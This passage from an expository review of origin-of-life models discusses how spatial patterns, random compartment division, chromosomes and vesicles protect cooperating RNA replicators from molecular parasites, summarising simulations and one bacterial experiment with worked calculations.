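A strong parasite could still sweep through this system. But if even one peripheral spiral escaped the first attack, it gradually pushed the parasites out, and the original pattern returned. The gradient had added a source of new spirals, which the uniform surface lacked. A smooth gradient with one fastest region is a special case of an uneven surface, however. Scheuring and colleagues conclude that spatial hypercycles remain vulnerable to parasites in heterogeneous habitats.

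Clusters can protect a hypercycle even without spirals. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Sardanyés and Solé studied the smallest possible hypercycle, in which two members help each other equally. They found the same three possible outcomes in a well-mixed model and a cellular automaton: the parasite dies out, everything dies out, or the hypercycle and the parasite coexist.

In the well-mixed model, coexistence required an exact balance of rates. On the grid, it occurred over a much wider range of rates. The molecules gathered in fluctuating clusters, which gave the hypercycle some resistance to parasites. A parasite that destroys a cluster loses the molecules that help it replicate, and must then cross empty space to reach another cluster. Faster diffusion reduced this resistance because it carries parasites across the gaps and brings the system closer to being well mixed.

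### The cost of helping

The simplest spatial models assume that giving help costs the helper nothing, although a replicase cannot be copied while it is copying another molecule. Boerlijst and Hogeweg added this cost in *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions* by letting each member suppress its helper at a rate s. The help outweighs the suppression only if

kd > sr

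With their values of 0.5 for help, 0.05 for decay and 0.1 for unaided copying, the balance tips when s exceeds 0.25.

Beyond that point, rings with an odd number of members can still form spirals, but rings with an even number split into patches that contain every other member. In a ring of four, some patches hold members 1 and 3 and others hold 2 and 4. One kind slowly replaces the other, so half the members are lost. These patches also tend to outcompete spirals. A mutant that shortens an odd ring to an even one can easily start such patches if it arises near the centre of a spiral, where all the members are present. Boerlijst and Hogeweg concluded that help that harms the helper tends to break the hypercycle.

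Mutants that shorten the ring are a threat even when helping another member doesn't disadvantage the helper. Scheuring and colleagues expected these mutants to reduce the ring to four members, which would eliminate the spirals and their protection against parasites. In the results Hogeweg lists, however, a five-member ring resisted a mutant that would have shortened it to four, but a six-member ring displaced a seven-member one.

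### Parasites that keep arising

Researchers studying spirals usually introduced a parasite after the hypercycle was established. Hogeweg stresses this limitation in her lecture notes, where she says the spatial hypercycle has only limited stability when its members keep mutating. She repeats in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2025) that spirals are vulnerable to ongoing mutation. She considers spirals a new level of selection but not a new level of replicators, because they do not copy themselves, and nothing rebuilds them once they are destroyed.

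If strong parasites can arise in the cores of spirals and no new spirals form, the spirals only delay the parasites' takeover, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each core makes 50 copies per rotation, that one copy in 10,000 is a strong parasite, and that a strong parasite arising in the core always destroys the spiral. Each spiral then lasts 200 rotations on average. A surface with ten spirals loses the last one after about 590 rotations on average, and a surface with a hundred loses it after about 1,040, which is less than twice as long.

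The result changes if new spirals form at least as fast as parasites destroy old ones. Hogeweg and Boerlijst's gradient is one way this could happen, but they tested it against an invading parasite, not a steady supply of mutants.

Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler included a steady supply of mutants, and their hypercycle survived. They simulated chains of 56 bases on a grid of 200 by 200 squares, with an error rate of 0.035% per base, so about 2% of copies contained a mistake. Mutation kept producing parasites, and a few were present almost all the time. The spirals became less regular but remained stable.

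However, most of the new parasites were weak, and the hypercycle usually eliminated them before they could evolve the folded shape that a strong parasite needs. In the calculation above, every new parasite is strong from the start. So whether spirals withstand continual mutation depends on how often a single copying error produces a strong parasite.

### An experiment with bacteria

In *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial mutualists and their parasites*, Amor, Montañez and colleagues (2017) used engineered *E. coli* to test whether spatial structure protects cooperators from parasites. Two strains each leaked an amino acid that the other could not make, one leaking leucine and the other isoleucine. In a medium without either amino acid, the two strains grew together but neither grew alone. A third strain, the parasite, took up one of the leaked amino acids and supplied neither.

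For the well-mixed case, Amor and colleagues grew the bacteria in shaken liquid at 37°C, with equal starting densities and nine replicates. Both cooperating strains grew less when the parasite was present. In their discussion, the researchers describe the parasite as killing the cooperators in liquid, but their main measurements show only restricted growth.

For the spatial case, Amor and colleagues placed 0.4-microlitre drops on agar, a firm gel, and let the colonies spread for four days. The parasite could not grow with only one of the cooperating strains. With both, it did well at first but then fell further and further behind the colony's advancing edge in all but a few places. A patch of parasites pushes the two cooperating strains apart, so they exchange amino acids less efficiently and the colony grows more slowly there. Nearby areas without parasites spread faster and take the open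 space. In computer simulations of the colonies, the parasite fell behind even when the researchers let it grow 10% faster than the cooperators.

The result depended on the medium. The parasite strain could break down ampicillin, an antibiotic that killed the other two strains. When the agar contained a lethal dose, this strain was no longer a parasite. The three strains spread together, and its share of the edge stayed roughly constant.

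*Synthetic Mutualism and the Intervention Dilemma* overstates the experiment's result by treating it as confirmation that space makes hypercycles stable against parasites. The bacteria exchange food, whereas the members of a hypercycle help to copy one another. Amor and colleagues advise caution with the term "hypercycle", although they had used it in the title of their preprint, *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial hypercycles and their parasites*. The experiment also had only two cooperating strains, so it could not test the protection that spirals give to longer rings. It is closer to the clusters of Sardanyés and Solé, except that the colonies were expanding into empty space. The parasite lost its place at the colony's edge, but the experiment did not show that it disappeared from the colony's interior.

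Four days is also too short to test Hogeweg's concern about parasites that keep arising by mutation. Amor and colleagues saw new mutants form their own sectors, at a rate of less than one per colony, but left them out of the main analysis. In one case, a mutant of a cooperating strain formed an unusually wide sector, which suggested that the mutation had changed how the strain interacted with its partner.

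## How does the stochastic corrector model keep useful genes together?

When compartments grow and divide, healthy ones can replace those that have failed, whereas spirals do not copy themselves and so are not rebuilt once parasites destroy them. Szathmáry and Demeter had already used this replacement of compartments in 1987, in the stochastic corrector model. In their model, competing genes stay together because selection acts on whole compartments as well as on the genes inside them. This requires a compartment to have enough copies of each gene to survive division, but not so many that all compartments become alike.

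### The steps of the model

The compartments are protocells, simple precursors of cells enclosed by a membrane. Each gene is a separate RNA molecule that copies independently of the others and also works as a ribozyme. The cycle has four steps:

1. The genes compete for building blocks, and some copy faster than others.
2. All the genes contribute to a shared metabolism. The compartment grows fastest with a balanced mix and cannot grow if a gene is missing.
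3. When the compartment reaches a certain size, it splits, and each molecule ends up in one daughter or the other at random.
4. Daughters with a better mix grow and divide sooner, so they leave more descendants.

In *Emergence and evolution of primeval metabolic systems*, Hubai (2013) considers these assumptions modest. Even an early membrane could have kept long molecules inside, and the first protocells probably could not control how they divided.

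In their 2017 review, Szilágyi and colleagues give the equations for two genes inside one compartment. With x₁ and x₂ as the amounts of the two genes, they are

dx₁/dt = ax₁(x₁x₂)^¼ − dx₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂)/K

dx₂/dt = bx₂(x₁x₂)^¼ − dx₂ − x₂(x₁ + x₂)/K

The term (x₁x₂)^¼ stands for the shared metabolism and falls to zero if either gene is missing. The constant d is the decay rate, K limits crowding, and a is greater than b, so gene 1 copies faster. Subtracting the growth rates per molecule gives

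d ln(x₁/x₂)/dt = (a − b)(x₁x₂)^¼

The right-hand side is positive as long as both genes are present. The ratio of gene 1 to gene 2 therefore keeps rising, even though gene 1 cannot survive without gene 2. As gene 2 becomes scarce, metabolism slows until copying no longer makes up for decay, and both genes vanish.

Compartments must divide before this decline is complete. The model therefore works only if they are small, divide early, and exchange almost no genes with one another.

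### Why random division helps

Suppose a compartment divides when it holds 20 molecules, and by then it has 12 copies of the faster gene and 8 of the slower. If it divided its contents exactly in half, each daughter would receive 6 copies of the faster gene and 4 of the slower. The daughters would start with their parent's imbalance, and the faster gene would increase it further. If this happened in every compartment, the slower gene would eventually disappear.

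Now suppose that each daughter still receives ten molecules, but drawn at random. In nearly half of all divisions, one daughter regains the balance, with five copies of each gene, while the other becomes more unbalanced, with seven copies of the faster gene and three of the slower.

Selection between compartments can then favor the more balanced daughter. If growth is proportional to the square root of the product of the two genes' shares, the 7:3 daughter grows at 92% of the speed of the 5:5 daughter. If both lineages kept these proportions, the balanced one would have 1.8 times as many descendants as the other after doubling ten times. But the faster-replicating gene starts gaining again at once, so the correction has to recur at later divisions.

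The 5:5 and 7:3 daughters produced by random division grow at an average of 96% of the maximum speed, whereas two 6:4 daughters produced by exact division would grow at 98%. Biologists call the loss of growth and survival caused by random division the assortment load. Exact division avoids this loss in the short term, but it leaves no differences between daughters for selection to act on.

Szathmáry and Demeter applied Eigen's mathematics of mutating sequences to compartments and showed that the correction can continue indefinitely. They treated each compartment's mix of genes like a sequence, and the changes in that mix from random copying and division like mutations. In a large population, the proportions of compartments with each mix become stable, and the best mix always remains present. In a small population, chance can eliminate the good mixes, and a compartment that has lost a gene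 altogether cannot regain it by dividing.

### How many copies should a compartment hold?

If a compartment has m copies of a gene before it divides, a given daughter misses all of them with probability (½)^m. With n genes at m copies each, the daughter receives at least one copy of every gene with probability

(1 − (½)^m)^n

With ten genes at four copies each, the probability that a daughter inherits at least one copy of every gene is (15/16)^10, or about 52%. Each division therefore produces an average of 1.05 viable daughters, barely enough to replace the parent. With three copies of each gene, the average falls to 0.53 and the population dies out. With ten copies, about 99% of daughters inherit all ten genes.

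More copies also make the daughters more alike. A daughter receives m/2 copies of a gene on average, with a standard deviation of √m/2, so the typical relative deviation is 1/√m:

| Copies of each gene before division | Daughters lacking at least one of ten genes | Typical deviation in a gene's copy number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 50% |
| 6 | 15% | 41% |
| 10 | 1% | 32% |
| 100 | practically none | 10% |
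| 1,000 | practically none | 3% |

If the faster-replicating of two genes has become 10% more common than the other by the time a compartment divides, chance can erase that lead in some daughters. This happens in roughly a quarter of daughters when there are about 100 copies of each gene, but in fewer than one in a trillion when there are about 10,000. Compartments with that many copies differ too little for selection between them to have much effect, while the faster gene keeps gaining inside every compartment.

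Having many copies of each gene also slows improvement. *A New Replicator* points out that favourable mutations become diluted when a protocell holds too many genes. If a mutation doubles the activity of one of 100 copies of a ribozyme, the total activity of those copies rises by only 1%.

Whether large groups are a disadvantage depends on competition inside the compartment. In *Selection for Replicases in Protocells*, a mutant that has lost its catalytic ability replicates no faster than a working replicase. Larger groups then do no harm and can even help, because replicases more often share a compartment with other replicases.

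### The second error threshold

Hubai and Kun simulated protocells to find how many genes they can keep when they divide at random. The population was constant, usually at 1,000 cells. At each step, they picked a cell with probability proportional to its metabolic activity and copied one of its ribozymes. Activity increased with the number of ribozymes and the evenness of the mix, and fell to zero if a gene was missing. When a cell reached its maximum number of ribozymes, it divided them at random between two daughters, which replaced it and another cell chosen at random.

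When all genes were copied at the same rate, about 100 genes could coexist if cells held an average of 10,000 ribozymes just after division, or about 100 copies of each gene. The population usually reached equilibrium within 50,000 divisions, and Hubai and Kun followed the surviving populations for 100,000. In these conditions, the compartments kept the genes together rather than just slowing their loss.

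The change from survival to extinction was abrupt. When cells divided at 2,160 ribozymes, all were viable with fewer than 18 genes, and none were viable with more than 45. Hubai and Kun call this limit on the number of genes the second error threshold. It comes from random division and unequal copying, so it would exist even if every copy were perfect, unlike the first threshold, Eigen's, which comes from copying errors within a sequence.

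Researchers found that, as a rule of thumb, the largest number of genes a cell can keep together is about the square root of the maximum number of ribozymes it can hold. Doubling the number of genes therefore requires a cell that can hold about four times as many ribozymes.

We can estimate roughly how the number of molecules a compartment needs grows with the number of genes, n. If there are m copies of each gene, the squared relative deviation in a gene's copy number is about 1/m after one division. Growth in this model depends on the product of the genes' shares, so each gene's deviation lowers the logarithm of that product by about 1/(2m), and n genes lower it by about n/(2m). To keep this loss constant as genes are added, m must rise in proportion to n, so the total number of molecules must rise in proportion to n². The random choice of molecules to copy adds a similar amount of unevenness.

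The main danger seems to be imbalance that builds up over many divisions. Eight copies of each gene would be enough to sustain a population with 100 genes if the only danger were that a daughter might miss a gene at a single division, but Hubai and Kun needed far more.

Unequal copying rates sharply reduce the number of genes that can coexist. When all genes but one were 10% worse as targets for the replicase, even 12 genes could not coexist in cells that divided at 25,920 ribozymes. The population could keep many more genes when only one gene was 10% worse than the rest. The abstract's claim that the system tolerates differences of about 10% refers to this second case. The system tolerated differences of 1% in every arrangement that Hubai and Kun tried.

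They also found that larger cells can do worse when copying rates differ. For two genes with a 10% difference, the mix was most even at about 80 ribozymes per cell and became less even above 100. Larger populations of cells also helped little. At 2,160 ribozymes, increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 cells did not rescue any cells with more than 45 genes.

Hubai and Kun estimate that a cell run by ribozymes would need between 60 and 88 genes, so a limit of 100 would be enough. They note that more than three genes can also coexist in the package model of Niesert and colleagues. In that model, packages that had every gene divided at the same rate whatever their mix, so selection did not restore balance until a gene was lost. But Niesert's group included harmful mutations and parasites, which Hubai and Kun left out, so the limit of about 100 genes may be too high for cells with frequent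 mutations.

Other researchers are sceptical that a protocell could hold so many separate genes. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* says the model shows that a population can survive although some daughters die, but that it is hard to imagine more than a handful of kinds of gene in such a protocell. In simulations for *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off*, protocells could start from a random pool of catalytic RNA only if the metabolic system was small, with a size of three to five. Larger systems had a chance only if the first protocells enclosed samples of a community that had already evolved on a mineral surface. Hubai and Kun began with perfectly balanced cells, so their result concerns whether a cell can keep 100 genes once it has them. They suggest that cells acquired the genes one at a time.

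### Comparison with enclosed hypercycles

A hypercycle can also be enclosed in compartments, where its members help one another directly as well as sharing the compartment's fate. In 2002, Elias Zintzaras and colleagues compared this enclosed hypercycle with the stochastic corrector model. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, both kept their genes together, but the stochastic corrector survived higher rates of harmful mutation and accumulated fewer of these mutations at equilibrium. The enclosed hypercycle reached a higher average fitness.

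The hypercycles in this comparison had only two members, too few for a mutant to bypass one of them. Szilágyi and colleagues expect the stochastic corrector to do better in comparisons with more genes, because longer hypercycles can lose members through short cuts. In the stochastic corrector model, each gene contributes to the whole compartment rather than to one particular other gene, so a mutant has no link to redirect.

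### Joining genes into a chromosome

Genes compete inside a compartment because they replicate separately. If they join end to end in a chromosome, they replicate together, and none can outnumber the others. They also enter the same daughter compartment at division. When a compartment with four copies of each of ten separate genes divides, 48% of daughters lack a full set, compared with 6% when the compartment has four chromosomes that each carry all ten genes.

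Linking genes into a chromosome slows their copying. If a replicase moves along its template at constant speed, a chromosome of ten genes takes ten times as long to copy as a single gene. Loose genes therefore outgrow chromosomes inside any one compartment. Because a chromosome is a single long chain, it is also subject to the first error threshold.

In *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (2020), Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues simulated this conflict with genes of 100 units each. Templates could join, break and exchange genes, and a chromosome of n genes copied n times more slowly than a single gene. Chromosomes spread in every case they analysed. In one simulation with three essential genes and an error rate of 0.1% per unit, about half of all genes ended up on chromosomes with exactly one copy of each, 21% ended up on chromosomes with two of each, and only 6% remained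 separate.

When the researchers prevented chromosomes from breaking, pairs of genes spread first and triplets then replaced them. Growing in stages reduced the disadvantage a longer chromosome faced at each step, since a triplet takes only one and a half times as long to copy as a pair.

To find out why chromosomes succeeded, Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues removed most of the assortment load by making each compartment divide its genes and chromosomes equally. Stable chromosomes then failed to form. The main advantage of chromosomes was therefore that they made random division less damaging. They did not eliminate the damage, because compartments still divided their chromosomes at random and needed several copies of them. Stochastic correction continued, but now acted on chromosomes.

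Average fitness also depended on compartment size. It peaked when compartments divided at about 20 genes if three kinds of gene were essential, and at about 35 if five were. Above those sizes it slowly declined, which the researchers attribute to weaker selection between groups.

Simulations in *Early evolution of efficient enzymes and genome organization* suggest that a full set of highly specialised metabolic enzymes was unlikely to evolve before chromosomes did. While genes are separate, each additional kind of gene increases the assortment load, which favours a few ribozymes that each do several jobs.

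Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues also tested parasites that contributed nothing to metabolism and copied 50% faster than the best useful genes. They made 25% of all templates parasitic at the start, before any chromosomes existed. The parasites' share began to fall in the second generation and was practically zero after about 16 generations. This is a strong result against a single invasion, but the researchers say the parasites disappeared completely because mutation could not produce new ones of this kind in the simulation.

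### Protocells with and without replicators

The stochastic corrector model assumes that a compartment needs its genes. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, considers an earlier stage, when protocells could live without them. He proposes that the first protocells contained only self-sustaining chemical reactions. Replicators then arose inside them, probably as parasites that consumed the protocells' resources, and became permanent only after some began to benefit their hosts. Protocells with replicators therefore had to compete with protocells that had none and lost no resources to them.

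Koonin's account draws on simulations that he, Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues reported in *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life* (2023). Protocells shared 30 units of resources in each round. Each protocell could take up at most one unit, spent 0.3 on upkeep and tried to divide once it had stored more than five. A protocell with no replicators had a 60% chance of dividing successfully and died if it failed. Helpful replicators raised this chance in proportion to their share of the protocell's replicators, up to 100% when they made up two thirds. Parasites could not replicate without the helpful replicators, but in the harshest case their copying rate was 100 times that of the helpful ones.

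Protocells carrying replicators won only under particular conditions, the first of which was slow copying. With one copying or death event per protocell in each round of feeding, the parasites increased briefly, and then protocells that contained only helpful replicators took over the population. With 15 events per round, the parasites spread before such protocells could appear, and the empty protocells won. Koonin describes the successful case as one replication per division. But in the simulations a typical protocell needed about four rounds or more between divisions, so the rates of replication and division were similar, not equal.

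The second condition was random division, which occasionally produced a daughter with helpful replicators and no parasites. That daughter's descendants got the full benefit of the helpful replicators without the burden of parasites. When division was symmetrical, every daughter of a protocell with two or more parasites inherited some of them, and the carriers always lost to empty protocells. Protocells also had to use resources efficiently enough to support both their own division and the copying of their replicators.

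"Random division" can mean several things, and the choice makes a large difference. In the version most favourable to the carriers, every possible way of splitting each type of replicator was equally likely, so very uneven divisions were common. Babajanyan and colleagues calculate that a given daughter then receives at least two helpful replicators, the minimum for copying, and no parasites with probability

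(1/(P + 1)) × (1 − 2/(H + 1))

where H and P are the numbers of helpful replicators and parasites in the parent. With ten of each, this is 7.4%. In a second version, the daughters differed randomly in size and received replicators in proportion, which gives 1.9%. Carriers then won only with slow copying and frequent division. If each molecule instead went to either daughter with equal probability, as in Hubai and Kun's model, the figure would be only about 0.1%. Koonin's case for random division is therefore strongest if the first protocells divided very unevenly.

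The model also rules out a division of labour that the stochastic corrector allows. Babajanyan and colleagues combined helpful replicators that could not copy themselves with parasites that could copy both kinds. Protocells with only the helpful kind divided most successfully but soon lost their replicators, because nothing copied them. Those with both kinds could keep copying their replicators but could not compete. Koonin concludes that the first lasting replicators must have carried their own copying machinery as well as helping the protocell. In the stochastic corrector model, one replicase can serve all the genes because a compartment that lacks any essential gene cannot grow, whereas in Koonin's model a protocell that loses its replicators joins the population of empty protocells.

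The simulations do not show whether carriers could withstand a constant supply of new parasites. Babajanyan and colleagues left out mutations that turn helpful replicators into parasites, assuming they are rare, so once a protocell had lost all its parasites, its descendants could not acquire any more.

Koonin suggests that random division later became a disadvantage. If every replicator carries its own copying machinery, a protocell has to maintain many copies of the same machinery, so selection favours joining replicators into a larger genome with only one copy. When a protocell has only one or a few such genomes, random division can leave a daughter with none, so the benefits of accurate division come to outweigh its drawbacks. But accurate division also passes parasites to both daughters, so Koonin expects defences that recognise and attack parasite sequences to have evolved alongside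 it.

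## Do self-organised waves protect replicators as well as enclosed compartments do?

Protocells resist parasites because healthy ones divide and replace those that fail. The patterns that molecules form on an open surface can multiply too. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, simulated the same replicase and parasite on a surface and inside vesicles (small membrane-enclosed sacs). On the surface, the molecules organised themselves into travelling waves. Both the waves and the vesicles kept the replicase alive while the parasites evolved, and neither was better in every respect. The two systems tolerated mutation in similar ways, but the parasites could evolve in opposite directions in them.

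### The same molecules in two settings

In both settings, a replicase binds a template and copies it if a nearby square is empty. The parasites switch rapidly between a folded and an unfolded shape, and a replicase can copy them only when they are unfolded.

Each parasite has a binding strength, k, and spends a fraction, l, of its time folded, with both values between 0 and 1. It binds a free replicase at the rate k(1 − l) and detaches at the rate 1 − k. It does the most harm when k is high and l is low. Only the parasites mutated. In each new parasite, k and l each had a 1% chance of changing, by at most 0.05 in either direction.

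Takeuchi and Hogeweg modelled the surface as a cellular automaton of 512 by 512 squares. To model vesicles, they overlaid a second grid that marked which squares belonged to which vesicle, and no molecule could cross a membrane. Each vesicle had a target size, which rose when folded parasites produced membrane and otherwise shrank. Vesicles with larger targets pushed their neighbours aside. A vesicle larger than 1,000 squares split in two, and each molecule stayed in the half where it lay. Molecules diffused ten times as fast inside vesicles as on the surface, which kept the contents mixed and prevented waves from forming there.

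The parasites in these vesicles are not pure parasites, because they help their vesicle grow. Takeuchi and Hogeweg therefore ran another version without this benefit. They gave the vesicles another advantage by ignoring the need to take in building blocks through the membrane, a burden that Eigen and Schuster had stressed.

In a well-mixed population, a replicase and a parasite with fixed properties can coexist at steady levels if the parasite folds often enough to offset how strongly it binds (k). A parasite with k = 0.55 must be folded at least 9% of the time, one with k = 0.7 at least 40%, and one with k = 1 at least 77%. Mutation destroys this balance, because any parasite that binds more strongly or folds less replaces the milder one. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg let parasites evolve on a well-mixed grid, the parasites became more and more harmful until everything died out.

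### The life of a wave

Replicases at the front of a travelling wave spread into empty squares. Parasites follow and multiply by exploiting the replicases until both die out locally, which leaves empty space behind the wave. Takeuchi and Hogeweg used a larger grid of 1,536 by 1,536 squares to trace individual waves. They fixed k at 1 and let only l mutate, at the much higher rate of 19%.

As a wave travelled, the parasites at its back evolved to fold less, so the wave became more heavily parasitised. New waves usually began when a few replicases at the front escaped the parasites behind them. At least two had to escape, since a replicase cannot copy itself. They founded a new population that nearby parasites soon reached, and the replicases and parasites together formed a new wave.

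Most new waves came from parts of old waves where the parasites were milder. Replicases escape more easily from mild parasites, and the new wave they start is also more likely to survive. A young wave is narrow, so harmful parasites can overrun it from back to front before it has spread.

Waves have the three properties that natural selection requires. They vary because slow diffusion lets different parasites persist in different places, even within one wave. They inherit traits because a new wave's parasites descend from a small group in the old one. Some waves also produce more new waves than others. In Hogeweg's view, the spiral waves of a hypercycle cannot reproduce in this way.

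Selection between waves makes parasites milder only up to a point. Waves with very mild parasites leave little empty space between them, so more harmful parasites can spread from one wave to the next. In a direct contest, parasites folded 55% of the time displaced milder ones folded 70% of the time.

### The life of a vesicle

Vesicles age in much the same way. In one simulation, Takeuchi and Hogeweg fixed l at 0.5, started k at 0.8 and recorded the average k in every vesicle. This average tended to rise within each vesicle, but the lineages of vesicles in which it rose a lot died out. All the vesicles alive at any later time descended from ones whose parasites bound weakly.

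As in the stochastic corrector model, vesicles differed by chance in how many of each kind of molecule they held, but here they also differed in how harmful their parasites were. Daughter vesicles inherited their parent's molecules, and those that happened to receive milder parasites lived longer or divided more.

The number of vesicles also mattered. This simulation used a grid of 150 by 150 squares, which has room for about 50 vesicles of average size, compared with about 600 on the main grid. The whole population died out at a 1% mutation rate, so Takeuchi and Hogeweg halved the rate to 0.5%.

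Parasites also made selection between vesicles more effective. In an earlier model by the same researchers, templates copied themselves without a replicase, so parasites could not cause a collapse and vesicles rarely died. Selection between them worked only if the researchers imposed a high death rate. In the 2009 model, the most harmful parasites killed the vesicles they were in, which made room for other vesicles.

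### Founding new waves or lasting longer

A wave on its own can last far longer than a single vesicle, even after its parasites have become more harmful. Most waves end when they collide with another wave or reach the edge of the grid, so selection among waves acts mainly on how readily they produce new ones. Over the long run, the waves became smaller and more numerous. A vesicle is more likely to die from its own parasites, so selection among vesicles acts by default on how long they last.

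This difference can reverse the direction in which parasites evolve. In both settings, the parasites first settled into a trade-off where those that bound more strongly also spent more time folded. On the surface, they then evolved to bind more strongly and fold more. Parasites in vesicles did the same, but only because folded parasites produced membrane. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg gave every vesicle with at least one parasite a fixed target size, the parasites evolved to bind more weakly and fold less.

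A rough calculation shows why. A replicase completes a copy at a rate equal to the share of free space around it, θ, and a bound parasite detaches at the rate 1 − k. If we ignore decay, the probability that a binding leads to a copy is θ/(θ + 1 − k). Multiplying this by the binding rate gives the parasite's copying rate for a given amount of free replicase. The table compares a weakly binding parasite with a strongly binding one, each folded just enough for steady coexistence in the well-mixed equations.

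| | Weak binder (k = 0.55) | Strong binder (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time folded | 9% | 77% |
| Binding rate | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Copying rate when almost all space is free | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Copying rate when 20% of space is free | 0.15 | 0.23 |

A new wave starts in nearly empty space, where the strong binder multiplies more slowly because it is usually folded. This gives the replicases more time to spread, so waves with strong binders start new waves more successfully. An established vesicle is crowded, so the weak binder takes over more slowly there because it often comes loose before the replicase finds space for a copy.

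Whether slow change helps a vesicle depends on the mutation rate. When mutation is rare, selection between vesicles keeps the parasites mild enough for steady coexistence. Strong binders then make vesicles last longer, because the mixture returns to balance quickly after a chance disturbance. When mutation is frequent, the parasites in most vesicles are already too harmful for steady coexistence. Strong binders then speed up the collapse, so vesicles with weak binders last longer.

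Biologists call this second outcome the survival of the flattest. Selection favours the vesicles whose death rate rises least as their parasites get worse, even though other vesicles would die less often if their parasites stayed mild. In vesicles that divided at 100 squares, strong binders won at mutation rates of up to 6%, above which the outcome switched abruptly. In vesicles that divided at 1,000 squares, weak binders won even at 1%, because a larger vesicle produces more mutants in its lifetime.

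Takeuchi and Hogeweg suggest that evolution on surfaces could produce stably folded RNA before folding had any use, and that such molecules might later acquire new functions. This is plausible within the model, but folding is one of only two parasite properties that can change in it.

### Conditions for survival

Takeuchi and Hogeweg first left out mutation and varied the diffusion rate on the surface and the size at which vesicles divide. Slower diffusion greatly widened the range of parasites that the surface population could survive. At a tenth of the standard rate, it survived almost any parasite. Molecules that barely move stay near their relatives, so replicases are surrounded by other replicases and parasites have more difficulty reaching them. Vesicle size made less difference, though no population survived if vesicles divided at fewer than 50 squares, probably because such small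 vesicles lost essential molecules too often at division.

With mutation, the two systems behaved more alike. The highest mutation rate they could survive fell as diffusion became faster or vesicles became larger, and the two curves had similar shapes. Both changes let more molecules interact locally, so chance produces smaller differences between waves or between vesicles, and harmful mutants arise more often in each. Slow diffusion lost much of its advantage in the surface system because, at high mutation rates, parasites evolved towards the most harmful type that the population could survive. The range of non-evolving parasites that a population can survive is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands evolving ones.

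Takeuchi and Hogeweg deliberately did not rank the two systems by these figures. A diffusion rate has no obvious match in vesicle size, and folded parasites were useful in only one of the systems. Their results support the claim that waves and vesicles protect replicators by similar means, but not that either system can withstand a higher mutation rate than the other.

Walls alone are not enough to produce selection between compartments. In a preliminary simulation, Takeuchi and Hogeweg used fixed compartments, like pores in rock, that could neither grow nor divide. Molecules moved across the walls at a hundredth of their rate inside the compartments. Large waves formed, typically spanning more than ten compartments, and selection between these waves was important to the population's survival.

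*Simulating the origins of life* tests the surface result with more realistic movement, based on the random motion of molecules in a liquid. The replicase and the parasite coexisted stably as long as the parasite was mild.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg also estimated what an experiment would require. A vesicle should hold about 100 replicators, or about 0.3 millimolar in a vesicle 100 nanometres wide and 0.3 nanomolar in one 10 micrometres wide. For the surface, they considered a laboratory method that grows colonies of RNA or DNA in a gel. About 4,000 molecules in the gel would lie within the distance a molecule travels in one generation, compared with about ten in their simulation, so the RNA would have to be far more dilute or move far more slowly. These estimates assume a replicase as fast as present-day proteins. The best RNA replicases available in 2009 were at least a thousand times slower,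 which would give the molecules much longer to mix.

### When the replicase evolves too

The replicases in the 2009 simulations could not mutate. Colizzi and Hogeweg let mutations change how readily replicases bind templates, and found a second kind of wave. When parasites were 1.1 to 1.4 times as good at binding as replicases, the waves were small and chaotic, and selection favoured starting new ones, as in 2009. When parasites were at least 1.7 times as good, replicases rarely escaped to start new waves. The waves became large and stable, and selection favoured those that lasted. Between these ranges, the kind of wave that formed depended on the starting conditions.

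In the large waves, replicases evolved to bind templates at close to the highest rate the simulation allowed. Harmful parasites left wide empty areas behind them, and the replicases that copied one another fastest filled these areas first. In the same simulation without parasites, the binding rate evolved down to the minimum needed for survival.

Colizzi and Hogeweg conclude that parasites can sustain replication, and one of their simulations supports this directly. When copying took longer and both replicases and parasites could evolve, the parasites sometimes became so mild that they died out. The replicases then lost the waves that had kept their binding rate high, and could die out too. They survived if some of them evolved into a new parasite-like lineage and waves formed again.

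### Specialised catalysts and templates

Copying an RNA chain produces its complement, a chain with matching bases, and copying the complement restores the original. *Evolutionary Conflict Leads to Innovation* adds this detail to a surface model by giving each replicator a plus and a minus strand. At first, both strands were equally good catalysts and templates. Mutation could then change how readily each strand copied plus strands and how readily it copied minus strands. The model had no separate class of parasites, so the exploiters were replicators that copied others less.

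The outcome depended on diffusion, measured as the average number of steps a molecule takes in its lifetime. Below 40 steps, each strand evolved to copy only the other kind, and neither specialised. Between 40 and 70 steps, the plus strand became the catalyst and the minus strand became the main template, a simple version of the division of labour between proteins and DNA. Above 70 steps, the population died out. The population survived only up to 30 steps when the two strands could not evolve different properties.

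Most of the gain came from the strands becoming unequal as templates. Replicators survived up to 80 steps when their strands could differ only as templates, and up to 40 when they could differ only as catalysts. When the minus strand is the better template, plus strands soon far outnumber minus strands. Each plus strand then spends less time copying others, because there are few good templates. The plus strands are also a reserve of possible templates. If a mutation makes them even slightly easier to copy, the replicators multiply much faster and can refill empty areas before the population collapses.

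This recovery gives waves time to form, and forming them seems to be the hardest part. Waves that had formed at 70 diffusion steps persisted when the researchers raised diffusion to 80, but a population that started at 80 died out.

Differences in catalytic activity between strands also helped. Strands with unequal activity grew faster than equally active strands with the same average where molecules were sparse. In crowded areas, many plus strands were stuck in unfinished copying, which slowed growth but left the minus strands free to serve as templates.

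Takeuchi and colleagues had already found the same specialisation inside vesicles, where it raised the maximum vesicle size at which replicators survived from 2,000 to 7,500 molecules. Specialisation therefore extends the protection that both waves and vesicles provide. Vesicles did not produce the arrangement in which each strand copies only the other. That arrangement relies on a strand staying close to the template that produced it.

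### Protection without waves

Limited movement can also protect cooperators that do not copy one another. In the metabolically coupled replicator system, each kind of RNA on a mineral surface catalyses one reaction in a shared metabolism that makes the building blocks of RNA. In a well-mixed population, the kind that replicates fastest would displace all the others, and the metabolism would then fail (Könnyű and Czárán, 2014, *Phenotype/genotype sequence complementarity and prebiotic replicator coexistence*).

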